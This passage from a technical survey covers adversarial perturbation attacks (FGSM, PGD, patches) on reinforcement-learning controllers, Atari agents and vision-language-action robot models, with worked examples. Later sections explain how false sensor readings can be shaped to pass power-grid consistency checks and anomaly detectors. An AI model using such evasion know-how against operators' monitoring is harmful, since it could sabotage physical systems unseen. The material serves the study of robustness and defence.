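The critic must evaluate the action in the true state, s. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original formula feeds the altered observation to both the critic and the policy. Its gradient therefore includes the effect of changing the state itself, which the attacker cannot do. They found the corrected version more successful.

The difference can reverse the attack. Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm, and a controller lowers the temperature by 0.8 degrees for every degree of excess it observes. The critic's value is the negative sum of the squared errors before and after the action, Q = −s² − (s + a)², where s is the excess temperature and a is the change the controller makes. The attacker can falsify the reading by 0.25 degrees.

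| Observed excess | Action | True excess afterwards | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no attack) | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.04 |
| 1.25 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1.16 |

The original formula has a gradient of −2.08, mainly because warmer rooms are worse, so the attacker raises the reading and accidentally helps the controller. The corrected gradient is 0.32, so the attacker lowers the reading.

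The corrected gradient would be zero if the policy already chose the action with the highest Q-value and that action lay inside the permitted range, because a tiny change in the action would not affect Q to first order. In the example it is nonzero only because the controller corrects 80% of the error, not all of it. For a nearly optimal policy, the sign of the gradient that FGSM follows would depend on whatever small imperfection remained.

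The attack also needs a good critic. Zhang and colleagues note that a poorly trained critic gives misleading directions, and that algorithms such as PPO learn only V(s), the value of a state, and not the value of individual actions. Minimising V(s + δ) finds an observation that looks like a bad state, but the policy may still respond to it sensibly. Their alternative, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic on data from running the finished policy, and penalises the critic if its output changes sharply when the action changes slightly.

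Attackers still use this kind of loss. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) attack a simulated running robot with a variant of FGSM. The variant passes the critic's gradient back through the policy while holding the critic's state input fixed, and it replaces the sign with a gradient step of fixed L2 length.

### Why squared distance gives FGSM nothing to follow

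With continuous actions there is no class boundary to cross. Almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so the action-change rate means little unless the experimenter sets a minimum change that counts. An obvious substitute loss is the squared distance between the perturbed action and the clean one:

L(δ) = ‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖²

If J is the matrix of derivatives of the actions with respect to the inputs, evaluated at s + δ, the chain rule gives the gradient as

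2Jᵀ(π(s + δ) − π(s))

At δ = 0 the two actions are identical, so the bracket is zero, which makes every entry of the gradient zero. The distance is smallest at the clean observation, and the gradient is zero at any smooth minimum. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the observation unchanged.

An experimenter could easily run into this by giving a standard attack program the controller's own output as the "true" value and squared error as the loss. The attack would have no effect, apart from any rounding noise, and the controller would look perfectly robust.

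A similar problem arises with probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the policy's probability minus the label's. If the label is the policy's full set of clean probabilities, every slope is zero. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a label that puts all its weight on one action.

A random start solves the immediate problem. For the heating controller, L(δ) = 0.64δ², whose slope is 1.28δ, so FGSM raises the reading if it starts from δ = 0.01 and lowers it if it starts from −0.01. The attacker can move the action by 0.2 degrees in either direction, and the squared distance is the same for both, but the previous table shows that one direction harms the controller and the other helps it. If the policy has several outputs, the starting point can also affect which of them the attack changes most, so it makes sense to try several starts.

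Zhang and colleagues' "maximal action difference" attack uses this distance, weighted by how much the policy normally varies each action. It takes many gradient steps with random noise added to get away from the zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues compared it with other attacks on simulated walking robots trained with PPO, whose inputs are normalised measurements instead of images. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs.

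| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Lower V | Action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

For Walker2d, attacking the same policy at the same ε reduces its reward by 3% with one loss and by 80% with another. A controller that withstands an attack using one loss may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack using a different one.

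Another option is to divide each continuous action into numbered intervals. Some vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, output movements this way. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) attacks such a model by summing seven cross-entropy losses, using the seven intervals the model chooses for the clean image as labels. This restores the class boundaries, but cross-entropy ignores the order of the intervals, so an attack that counts as successful may move the robot arm only slightly further than intended.

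### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with DQN and with two algorithms that produce action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. Each policy read the last four frames as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. For each game and algorithm, they attacked up to three of the best policies and averaged the score over ten plays per policy.

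Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable, particularly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, though the paper does not establish why. An ε of 0.001 cut many scores by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so an attacker could not send this perturbation through an 8-bit video feed and would have to alter the pixel values after the software had converted and rescaled the frames.

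At this ε, the L1 attack's budget of εd is about 28, so it can turn 28 pixel values from black to white. That is a tiny part of the input but more than enough to draw a false ball in Pong.

The attacks also worked without access to the target's weights. Perturbations computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than ones computed on the target itself, and those from a policy trained with a different algorithm did less still. In most games, even these reduced scores significantly, especially at larger ε. L1 perturbations lost the least effectiveness, and for most games and algorithms they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. A likely reason is that a false ball would mislead any competent Pong player, whereas faint changes to thousands of pixels exploit one network's weights.

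### Random noise and the timing of attacks

Kos and Song independently attacked an A3C policy for Pong that read frames of 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the policy, but noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced its score. FGSM succeeded with an ε between 0.001 and 0.005, so noise had to be roughly 10 to 50 times larger. The linear argument predicts a factor of about √1,764, or 42, for changes with random signs. The match is approximate, partly because their noise always brightened pixels.

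They then attacked only some of the frames, with ε at 0.001:

- Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the rest clean was not very effective.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing one for every frame.
- Perturbing only the frames where the policy's own value estimate exceeded a threshold was very effective. It took about 120 perturbations per game, while the ineffective every-tenth-frame attack used 125.

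The value estimate is high when the policy is close to scoring, so the third attack concentrates on moments when a mistake would be especially harmful. The loss is the same as before, and the value function only determines when to use it. These results come from a single game.

Other experiments support the finding that perturbations can be reused. Korkmaz found that sensitive directions are strongly correlated between different states of an Atari game, and in several cases between games. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the gradients from early frames of a driving simulator and applied one fixed perturbation to every later frame. The perturbation reduced the reward, whereas a fixed random one did not.

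Xiao and colleagues also trained a neural network to generate perturbations that minimise the reward over the whole drive, which is much closer to what an attacker wants than any single-step loss. In the driving simulator, this network reduced the reward more than FGSM did and caused significantly more crashes. Training the network requires many practice drives against the target policy, while FGSM requires none.

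### Why pixels and discrete actions suit FGSM

Like an image classifier, an Atari policy has thousands of inputs in the same units and range, so a single ε makes sense and many tiny changes can add up. By the earlier ε√n estimate for a linear unit, an FGSM step with ε = 0.001 changes the output by 0.17 with 28,224 pixels as input, but by only 0.006 with a controller's 31 measurements.

Discrete actions then magnify the change in the policy's output. If two actions have nearly equal scores, a shift of 0.17 can replace one with the other, while the same shift in a continuous output changes the action by only 0.17. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the game also repeated each chosen action for four frames. Cross-entropy with the policy's preferred action as the label has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so FGSM needs no random start.

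This explanation is plausible, but the Atari experiments do not separate the effect of pixels from the effect of discrete actions. *CIVA* (2026) includes one relevant comparison, using agents that see colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and learn to predict how their surroundings will change. An existing many-step gradient attack reduced the reward by 9.5% in Pong, which has discrete actions, and by 18.8% for a walking robot with continuous ones. The tasks differ in too many ways for this to settle the matter, but it gives no sign that discrete actions made the agents more vulnerable.

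### Image-based policies in 2025 and 2026

The *CIVA* result for Pong also shows that policies that read pixels are not always vulnerable. The attack visibly altered the images but lowered the score only from 21 to 19. Zhang and colleagues had attacked ordinary DQNs with ten-step PGD at only 1/255 and lowered the score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible.

Defences can have an even larger effect. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked a policy for the Atari game Freeway that uses an image-generating model to remove noise from each frame. An attack based on Huang and colleagues' idea of suppressing the best action changed the action in only 7.3% of steps at 15/255, and the policy still scored 29.4, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary DQN that is not under attack. But when Sun and colleagues used another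 image-generating model to create realistic but false scenes, the defended policy changed its action in 51.4% of steps and scored 10.6.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on FGSM for robots. It attacks OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in simulation with a perturbation size of 8/255. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

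| Task | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | −5 | −20 |
| Move one object near another | +6.7 | −20 |
| Open a drawer | −35 | −45 |

Each condition had 60 attempts, so the two small changes under FGSM could be chance, but the drop in drawer-opening success is too large for that. PGD did more damage on every task, which suggests that FGSM's single step often missed more damaging perturbations within the same limit.

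Using the policy's own action as the label assumes that this action is usually right. That assumption failed on a fourth task, picking up a can, where OpenVLA succeeded only 10% of the time without an attack. FGSM raised its success rate by 28 points, since pushing a policy away from its preferred action can help when that action is usually wrong. The paper excludes this task from its main comparisons.

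Stronger attacks have produced much higher failure rates. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) disrupts the model's internal representation of the image, so it needs no action label. With six steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255, it raised the failure rate to nearly 100% on some sets of simulated tasks.

Attacks on image-based policies also work outside simulation. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) placed a printed pattern, 18 centimetres square, in view of the camera guiding a real robot arm. Over 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Unlike an FGSM perturbation, the patch changes only a small part of the image, by any amount, so the attacker does not need access to the robot's software while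 it runs.

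## State inputs with mixed scales and correlated features

The battery controller's 31 inputs differ from pixels in that they have no common unit or range, there are far fewer of them, several rise and fall together, and some combinations can never occur.

### One epsilon, several units

Suppose a controller reads the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius and the grid voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. With ε = 0.05 in these units, FGSM can change the temperature by 0.05 degrees, which is less than the error of most thermometers. It can also change the voltage by 5% of its nominal value, which could make a normal reading look like a fault.

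Engineers usually rescale the inputs before training, in one of two ways:

- Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's smallest value in the training data and divides by its range, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
- Standardising subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

The table shows how far ε = 0.05 lets each reading move, in its original units, for some invented but realistic data.

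| | Temperature | Voltage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in the data | −5 to 40 °C | 0.95 to 1.05 | $0.05 to $2.00 |
| Standard deviation | 8 °C | 0.01 | $0.10 |
| Change allowed without scaling | 0.05 °C | 0.05 | $0.05 |
| Change allowed after min-max scaling | 2.25 °C | 0.005 | $0.10 |
| Change allowed after standardising | 0.4 °C | 0.0005 | $0.005 |

A single price spike to $2.00 sets the range for min-max scaling, so the attacker may move the price by 10 cents even if it almost always stays near 20 cents. The same ε allows about 20 times as much change in the price after min-max scaling as after standardising, and about six times as much change in the temperature. An ε for a controller therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the scaling.

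Scaling does not change the directions that FGSM chooses. If a program divides feature i by a positive number sᵢ, the gradient for the scaled feature is sᵢgᵢ, which has the same sign as gᵢ. In the original units, however, the feature now moves by εsᵢ. Whoever chooses the scaling therefore also chooses a separate budget for each feature, perhaps without noticing. An experimenter can instead set these budgets openly:

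δᵢ = εᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

predicted gain = ε₁|g₁| + ε₂|g₂| + …

The features still have separate limits, so this remains the best step for a linear loss.

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) use a separate ε for each state input because positions, angles and torques differ in scale and measurement error. They set ε to zero for any input the attacker cannot alter. Their method is a defence that computes, for each action, a guaranteed lower bound on the network's Q-value over all the true states the observation could represent, then takes the action with the highest bound. With a single ε, such a defence would be too cautious about some inputs and not cautious enough about others.

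There is no agreed rule for choosing the separate limits. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) replace the usual limit on δ with a limit on Ωδ, where Ω is a matrix the experimenter chooses. If Ω is diagonal, the limit for feature i is ε/Ωᵢᵢ. In one version, they allow larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the correct label, which prepares a model for the changes most likely to matter. LowProFool, an attack that He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) describe in *TabAttackBench*, instead uses these correlations to favour changes to less important features, on the theory that people are less likely to notice such changes.

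Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, argue that distances such as L2 and L-infinity have no meaningful interpretation when features differ in type and meaning. They prefer to count how many features the attacker changes. FGSM does badly by this measure because it changes every feature whose gradient is not zero.

### Thirty-one inputs instead of 150,528

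The 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, about 4,900 times as many as the battery controller, and each one adds a term to FGSM's predicted gain. If the gradient entries had the same average size in both networks, the gain at a given ε would be larger for the image by the same factor.

That comparison is probably too extreme. If the entries shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for many networks at the start of training, the ratio falls to √4,900, or about 70. An attacker would then have to move each of the 31 inputs by about 70/255, or 27%, of its range to match the effect of a single 8-bit step on the image, and an operator might well notice a change that large.

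Neither figure was measured on a controller. Training can make a policy depend heavily on a few inputs, such as the price and the battery's charge, and their gradient entries may then be far larger than the 1/√n estimate. FGSM's advantage over random changes of the same size also shrinks. For a linear unit with equal weights, it falls from a factor of 388 for the image to √31, or about 5.6.

FGSM can work on models with few inputs. He et al. attacked four types of classifier on eleven tabular datasets, eight of them purely numerical with 5 to 50 features. On the numerical datasets, FGSM's success rate was often close to PGD's, so one step was usually enough to find a harmful direction. But the perturbations were large. After min-max scaling, FGSM's success rate most often levelled off at ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for small photographs.

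Such large budgets also make overshooting more likely. On one of the tables, the success rate of a many-step attack on a transformer network fell from 100% to about 40% at the largest ε. Using more, smaller steps removed the decline.

### Attacking one feature at a time

An attack on a policy with few inputs may need to change only one of them. FGSM adapts easily to this by moving only the chosen feature, by ε in the direction of its gradient. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) tested this on DQN policies for small simulated tasks. Every input was a whole number, so ε had to be one too.

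They used a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely an event is over a whole run. The table shows how much each of three attacks increases the probability of a bad outcome. The "best attack" is the most harmful sequence of permitted changes to the one feature, which the model checker finds by considering every such sequence.

| Outcome | Feature | ε | Best attack on the feature | FGSM on the feature | FGSM on all features |
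|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | fuel level | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi never delivers its second passenger | "done" flag | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Collision with an obstacle | obstacle's position | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout in a small power grid | non-renewable energy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

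Applying FGSM to all the features made blackouts nearly certain but had no effect on bankruptcies. In the two taxi tests, it probably disrupted the policy too much to produce the outcome the attacker wanted, because a taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can strand one. Gross and colleagues note that attacks on a single feature work better when the policy must still make some correct decisions.

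The trading result shows that FGSM can miss serious weaknesses in a small policy. False prices within one unit of the true price can make bankruptcy very likely, yet neither version of FGSM came close to finding them. With one whole-number feature and ε = 1, the attacker can only lower the reading by one, leave it or raise it by one at each step. A tester can try all three, so a gradient saves little work. The model checker also considers later steps, whereas FGSM uses only the current one. Looking ahead becomes impractical when a task has too many states for the model checker to store.

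### Readings that cannot occur

Most perturbed images are still valid images once the attacker clips the pixels to their range. A vector of measurements has to satisfy more conditions, and Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort them into four types. For a building controller, they might look like this:

- Bounds: solar irradiance cannot be negative, so at night an attacker can only raise it.
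- Type: the day of the week is a whole number from 1 to 7. If the software rounds its inputs, a change of 0.3 disappears and a change of 0.6 turns Monday into Tuesday.
- Immutability: the attacker may have no way to alter some features, such as the controller's own clock.
- Relationships: one feature may depend on others, as a building's net consumption depends on its load, its solar output and what the battery is doing.

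Clipping keeps each feature within its bounds but doesn't preserve the relationships between features. For example, engineers often encode the time of day as a sine and a cosine so that 23:00 and 01:00 get similar values. Every real time is then a point on a circle of radius 1, such as (0.6, 0.8) for about 2:27 in the morning.

If both gradient entries are positive and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the point (0.6, 0.8), which represents 2:27, to (0.7, 0.9). The new point is √(0.49 + 0.81), or about 1.14, from the centre, so it is off the unit circle and does not represent a valid time. Clipping to [−1, 1] does not correct this, because both values are already in that range. Moving the point to the nearest place on the circle gives 2:31, a shift of only four minutes. If the second gradient entry is negative instead, FGSM produces (0.7, 0.7), which is almost exactly on the circle and represents 3:00,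 a shift of 33 minutes with the same ε.

Features that the attacker cannot alter reduce the gain because their terms drop out of the sum. In the battery study, 20 of the 31 inputs are readings or forecasts of weather and price. Suppose an intruder could alter only four readings from the building: load, solar generation, battery charge and net consumption. If all the gradient entries were equal, the predicted gain would fall to 4/31, or about an eighth, of the gain from attacking every input.

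Some researchers assume the attacker has even less access. *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm* (2020) trains an agent to mislead the controller of a small local grid. The agent observes five quantities, including the current load and solar power, but can falsify only the battery's reported charge. In one version, it can move that reading by no more than 5% from its true value. In this setting, FGSM would determine only whether to raise or lower that reading.

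### How much validity costs an attacker

Most measurements of how requiring valid inputs affects attacks come from classifiers of network traffic, websites and loans. Like controllers, these classifiers use mixed, related features, but their outputs do not feed back into later inputs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 13 studies that handle immutable features, feature ranges and types, and relationships between features together.

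Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from data, keeping every logical condition that no genuine example broke. They found 5,330 conditions for network traffic, using 11 features, and 1,995 for phishing websites, using 10 features. When they attacked classifiers with PGD, up to 82% of the resulting examples broke at least one condition.

Next, they tried to repair the invalid examples by changing a few more features, and counted any they could not repair as failed attacks. Enforcing the conditions this way restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. When an attack changed only the most influential feature at each step, at most 10% of its examples were invalid after ten steps, and they could repair almost all of those. With PGD, nearly 60% were invalid.

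A low success rate can also mean that the attack handles the conditions badly. Simonetto and colleagues compared their improved version of PGD, CAPGD, with an earlier version that adds a penalty for broken conditions to the loss. CAPGD recalculates any feature that the others determine, shortens its steps when progress stalls, and starts from both the original input and a random point. The table gives the percentage of inputs that three networks still classified correctly, counting invalid examples as correct.

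| Data and network | No attack | Earlier constrained PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

The loan classifier seemed completely robust under the earlier attack but had almost no robustness under CAPGD. The botnet data have 360 linear conditions, and neither gradient attack fooled any of the five networks trained on them. Simonetto and colleagues then added a slower evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, and accuracy on the botnet data fell by as much as 96.1 percentage points, so the gradient attacks had missed valid adversarial examples. Plain FGSM does not account for the conditions at all, so its failure on such data is poor evidence that a model is safe.

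### Correlated features

Two features can tend to move together even when no strict rule connects them. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95, such as temperature readings from neighbouring rooms. With ε = 0.1, FGSM might add (0.1, 0.1) or (0.1, −0.1). Both perturbations have the same size under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, but the second is much more unusual because it moves the readings in opposite directions.

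The sum of the two features has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1.97. Their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Adding (0.1, 0.1) raises the sum by 0.2, or 0.10 standard deviations, while adding (0.1, −0.1) raises the difference by 0.2, or 0.63 standard deviations.

These two numbers are the Mahalanobis distances of the perturbations. In general, this distance is

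√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In this example its rows are (1, 0.95) and (0.95, 1). If the features were uncorrelated, both perturbations would have a distance of 0.14.

An attacker who wants to stay plausible could limit the Mahalanobis distance to some value r instead of limiting each feature to ε. The best step then follows from the linear approximation:

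1. The task is to maximise g·δ while keeping δᵀΣ⁻¹δ at or below r².
2. Write δ = Σ^(1/2)u, where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The limit becomes ‖u‖₂ ≤ r, an ordinary limit on length.
3. The gain becomes (Σ^(1/2)g)·u. It is largest when u points along Σ^(1/2)g and has length r.
4. Converting back to the original features gives the step and its gain:

δ = rΣg / √(gᵀΣg)

predicted gain = r√(gᵀΣg)

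Multiplying the gradient by Σ turns the step towards directions in which the data vary a lot. The table shows the formulas applied to three gradients.

| Gradient g | Gain without correlation | Gain with correlation 0.95 | Best step with correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.41r | 0.32r | r(0.16, −0.16) |
| (1, 1) | 1.41r | 1.97r | r(0.99, 0.99) |
| (1, 0) | 1.00r | 1.00r | r(1, 0.95) |

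For g = (1, −1), the loss rises fastest when the two features move in opposite directions. They rarely do, so the limit cuts the gain by more than three quarters. For g = (1, 1), the correlation helps the attacker.

In the last row, feature 2 has no effect on the loss, but the best step moves it almost as far as feature 1 to keep the pair plausible. FGSM would not change feature 2. Moving only feature 1 would reach the limit at a change of 0.31r and achieve less than a third of the possible gain.

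Erdemir and colleagues train networks with a Mahalanobis limit on perturbations, but their method takes ordinary gradient steps and then shrinks the perturbation until it fits within the limit. One such step would gain only 0.31r in the last row, because shrinking a perturbation does not turn it towards Σg. Their training examples may therefore be weaker than the limit allows.

### Whether breaking correlations helps the attacker

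Boundary tilting is a good reason to expect perturbations that break correlations to be especially effective, because the training data contains no such combinations of inputs. Suppose two thermometers always agree to within 0.01. A controller that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and one that computes 5.5x₁ − 4.5x₂ will behave almost identically in normal use. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the first controller's output by 0.1 and the second's by 1.0.

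One result from Erdemir and colleagues counts somewhat against this argument. They trained spam detectors on 31 numerical features of Twitter accounts, one with ordinary L2 perturbations and the other with perturbations under a Mahalanobis limit. The second detector was stronger against FGSM, although its training discouraged perturbations that break correlations. If broken correlations were the main danger, it should have been weaker. The table gives the percentage of FGSM examples that each detector still caught.

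| Average size of training perturbations | FGSM ε | Ordinary training | Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40.2 | 81.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 33.0 | 79.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 74.4 | 94.5 |

The result of this comparison has other possible explanations. Erdemir and colleagues calculated the covariance only from legitimate accounts, so the training perturbations also tended to make spam look legitimate, which is what an attacker wants. With 31 features, an FGSM step of ε = 0.5 can have an L2 length of 2.8, so the test perturbations were much larger than the training ones.

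*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that attacks with norm limits, including FGSM, often produce outliers because the limits do nothing to preserve correlations between features. The paper counts an example as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance is improbably large. On most of the tables tested, nearly every FGSM example was an outlier. The rates were lower on some, such as 71% for one network on a table of speech sounds with five features. DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small L2 perturbation, usually produced far fewer outliers.

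Correlation is only part of the reason for those high rates. If 30 uncorrelated features each have a standard deviation of 0.15 after min-max scaling, an FGSM step of 0.3 moves every feature by two standard deviations, which is a Mahalanobis distance of 2√30, or about 11. The threshold for a 5% outlier test with 30 features is 6.6, so the step would fail the test even with no correlations to break. Some of the perturbations were also larger than ε = 0.3 allows. With five features, the L2 length should not exceed 0.67, but He and colleagues report an average of 1.05 for FGSM on one network.

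A neural network controller produces an action for any input, even an implausible combination of sensor readings. Unless a separate monitor checks for such combinations, an attacker has no reason to preserve the correlations between readings, and breaking them may make the attack much more effective.

### How consistency checks expose false readings

Power companies already check their measurements against one another. Afrin and Ardakanian (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, describe the standard method. The operator has m measurements and wants to estimate n unknown quantities, such as voltages, where m is larger than n. The check works as follows:

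1. Find the values of the unknown quantities that fit all the measurements best.
2. Calculate what each meter should have read if those values were correct.
3. Subtract this from the actual reading, divide by the meter's standard deviation, and square the result.
4. Add up the squares and compare the total with a chi-square threshold for m − n degrees of freedom, which random meter errors would rarely exceed.

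Suppose a main cable carries 100 amps and splits into two branches that carry 40 and 60. Each of the three currents has a meter with a standard deviation of 1 amp. The branch currents determine the main one, so there are three measurements but only two unknowns, which leaves one degree of freedom. If an attack with ε = 2 changes the readings to 98, 42 and 62, the branches add up to 104, 6 amps more than the main reading. The best fit spreads this mismatch equally over the three meters, so the squared residuals add up to 3 × 2², or 12. The 5% threshold for a chi-squared test with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test raises an alarm, even though each reading is only two standard deviations from the true current.

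After an alarm, the operator can fall back on an earlier estimate or remove the suspect measurement and estimate again. But the check requires more measurements than unknowns. If m equals n, the best fit normally matches every reading exactly, so the total is zero. Local distribution grids often have fewer meters than unknowns, and operators fill the gaps with values based on past data. Afrin and Ardakanian also showed in simulation that adversarial perturbations can often pass the standard check.

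Software can learn undocumented relationships between sensors from data on normal operation. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) looked for a weighted sum of the readings that stays close to zero whenever a plant runs normally. In data from a water treatment plant, this sum averaged 0.010 for normal readings and 0.169 for anomalous ones. In a water distribution system, the averages were 0.010 and 0.233.

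They then attacked neural networks that detect anomalies in the two systems. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network and kept the weighted sum near its normal value. PGD succeeded on 32.8% of inputs for the treatment plant and 1.0% for the distribution system. An attack designed to respect the relationship succeeded on 91.2% and 25.6%. Checking the learned relationship therefore stopped far fewer attacks when the attacker took it into account. But they used only one relationship per system, and a monitor in a real plant could check many more.

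FGSM can also make readings inconsistent over time. Suppose a room warms from 21.0 to 21.1 degrees between two time steps. With ε = 0.5, FGSM might raise the first reading to 21.5 and, because the gradient has changed sign, lower the second to 20.6. Both temperatures are believable, but the controller now receives readings that fall by 0.9 degrees instead of rising by 0.1. A change of sign can alter the difference between successive readings by up to 2ε.

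Broda-Milian and colleagues found this kind of trace in their attacks on the battery controller. With a carefully chosen budget, the perturbed observations were statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones, but the changes between consecutive observations had a clearly different distribution. A monitor could check these changes most easily for quantities that vary slowly, such as indoor temperature. Solar output can drop within seconds when a cloud passes, so a limit on its changes that is loose enough to avoid false alarms would also let larger perturbations through.

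## Why changing an action need not harm the controlled system

Even if an attacker's false readings get past every consistency check and change what a controller does, the system may still run almost as well as before. A misclassified image is a complete error, but a battery that charges at 4.8 kilowatts instead of 5 is only 0.2 kilowatt-hours short after an hour. If its owner later buys that energy at 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the attack has cost two cents. An experimenter who counts altered commands would still record an action-change rate of 100%.

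Everett and colleagues note that wrong actions, unlike wrong labels, affect later observations and vary greatly in how harmful they are. A controller must also act at every step, and a warning that its decision is unreliable does not determine what it should do instead.

When actions are continuous, mathematics also gives a reason to expect small losses. If a controller already chooses the best action and the long-run cost varies smoothly with the action, the cost curve is flat at that point, so a small error adds a cost roughly proportional to the square of the error. The error is roughly proportional to ε, so halving ε cuts the added cost to about a quarter, whereas it only halves the rise in a classifier's loss. The argument does not apply if the controller is far from optimal, if its actions are discrete, or if a small error can cause a crash.

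An attack with a low action-change rate can still do great harm if the few errors it causes are well timed, as in Kos and Song's attack on Pong.

### Oscillation and bias in a simple feedback loop

The following system is an illustration and does not model any real controller. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature. At each time step, the controller changes the temperature by u, using a reading that an attacker can falsify by up to ε:

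x′ = x + u, where u = −0.5(x + δ) and |δ| ≤ ε

Without an attack, the controller halves the error at every step. With an attack, x′ = 0.5x − 0.5δ, so a false reading shifts the temperature by at most 0.5ε. That shift then halves at every later step.

Suppose the attacker uses FGSM to make the action as large as possible, with u² as the loss. The gradient has the same sign as x, so the attacker exaggerates the error. When the room is too warm, the reading is even warmer, and the controller cools the room past its target. The next reading is then too cold, and the controller overshoots in the other direction. The temperature settles into an oscillation between A and −A, where

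0.5A − 0.5ε = −A, so A = ε/3

Now suppose the thermometer reads ε too low at every step. Then x′ = 0.5x + 0.5ε, and the temperature settles at x = ε, three times as far from the target. There the thermometer reads zero, so the controller does nothing.

The table shows both attacks with ε = 1, starting from the target temperature. Both begin with a low reading, because at x = 0 a low or a high reading enlarges the action equally.

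| Temperature error after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enlarge the action | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.38 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| Always read 1 degree too low | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

At every step, each attack changes the action by 0.5 degrees from what a true reading would have produced, so the two are equal on any measure of action change. They also do the same harm after one step. In the long run, however, the average squared error is 1/9 for the oscillation and 1 for the constant bias. Using a coin toss to make each reading 1 degree too high or too low gives 1/3, which is also worse than the oscillation. No attack within the limit does more harm in the long run than the constant bias, because |x′| can never exceed 0.5|x| + 0.5ε.

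The oscillating attack does little harm because its loss is poorly chosen. If the attacker instead uses the square of the next temperature error, x′², as the loss, the gradient at δ = 0 is −0.5x. Once the room is slightly too warm, FGSM lowers the temperature reading at every step, which produces the constant bias. But computing that loss requires a model of how the room responds to heating and cooling, which the policy network does not contain.

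### The state-adversarial decision process

In many systems, looking one step ahead is not enough even with a good model. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues defined the general problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set of states, s
- a set of actions, a
- a reward function, R
- the probability of reaching each next state, s′, after an action
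- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of false observations, all within the attacker's budget, that the agent may see instead of the true state s. The reward and the next state still depend on s.

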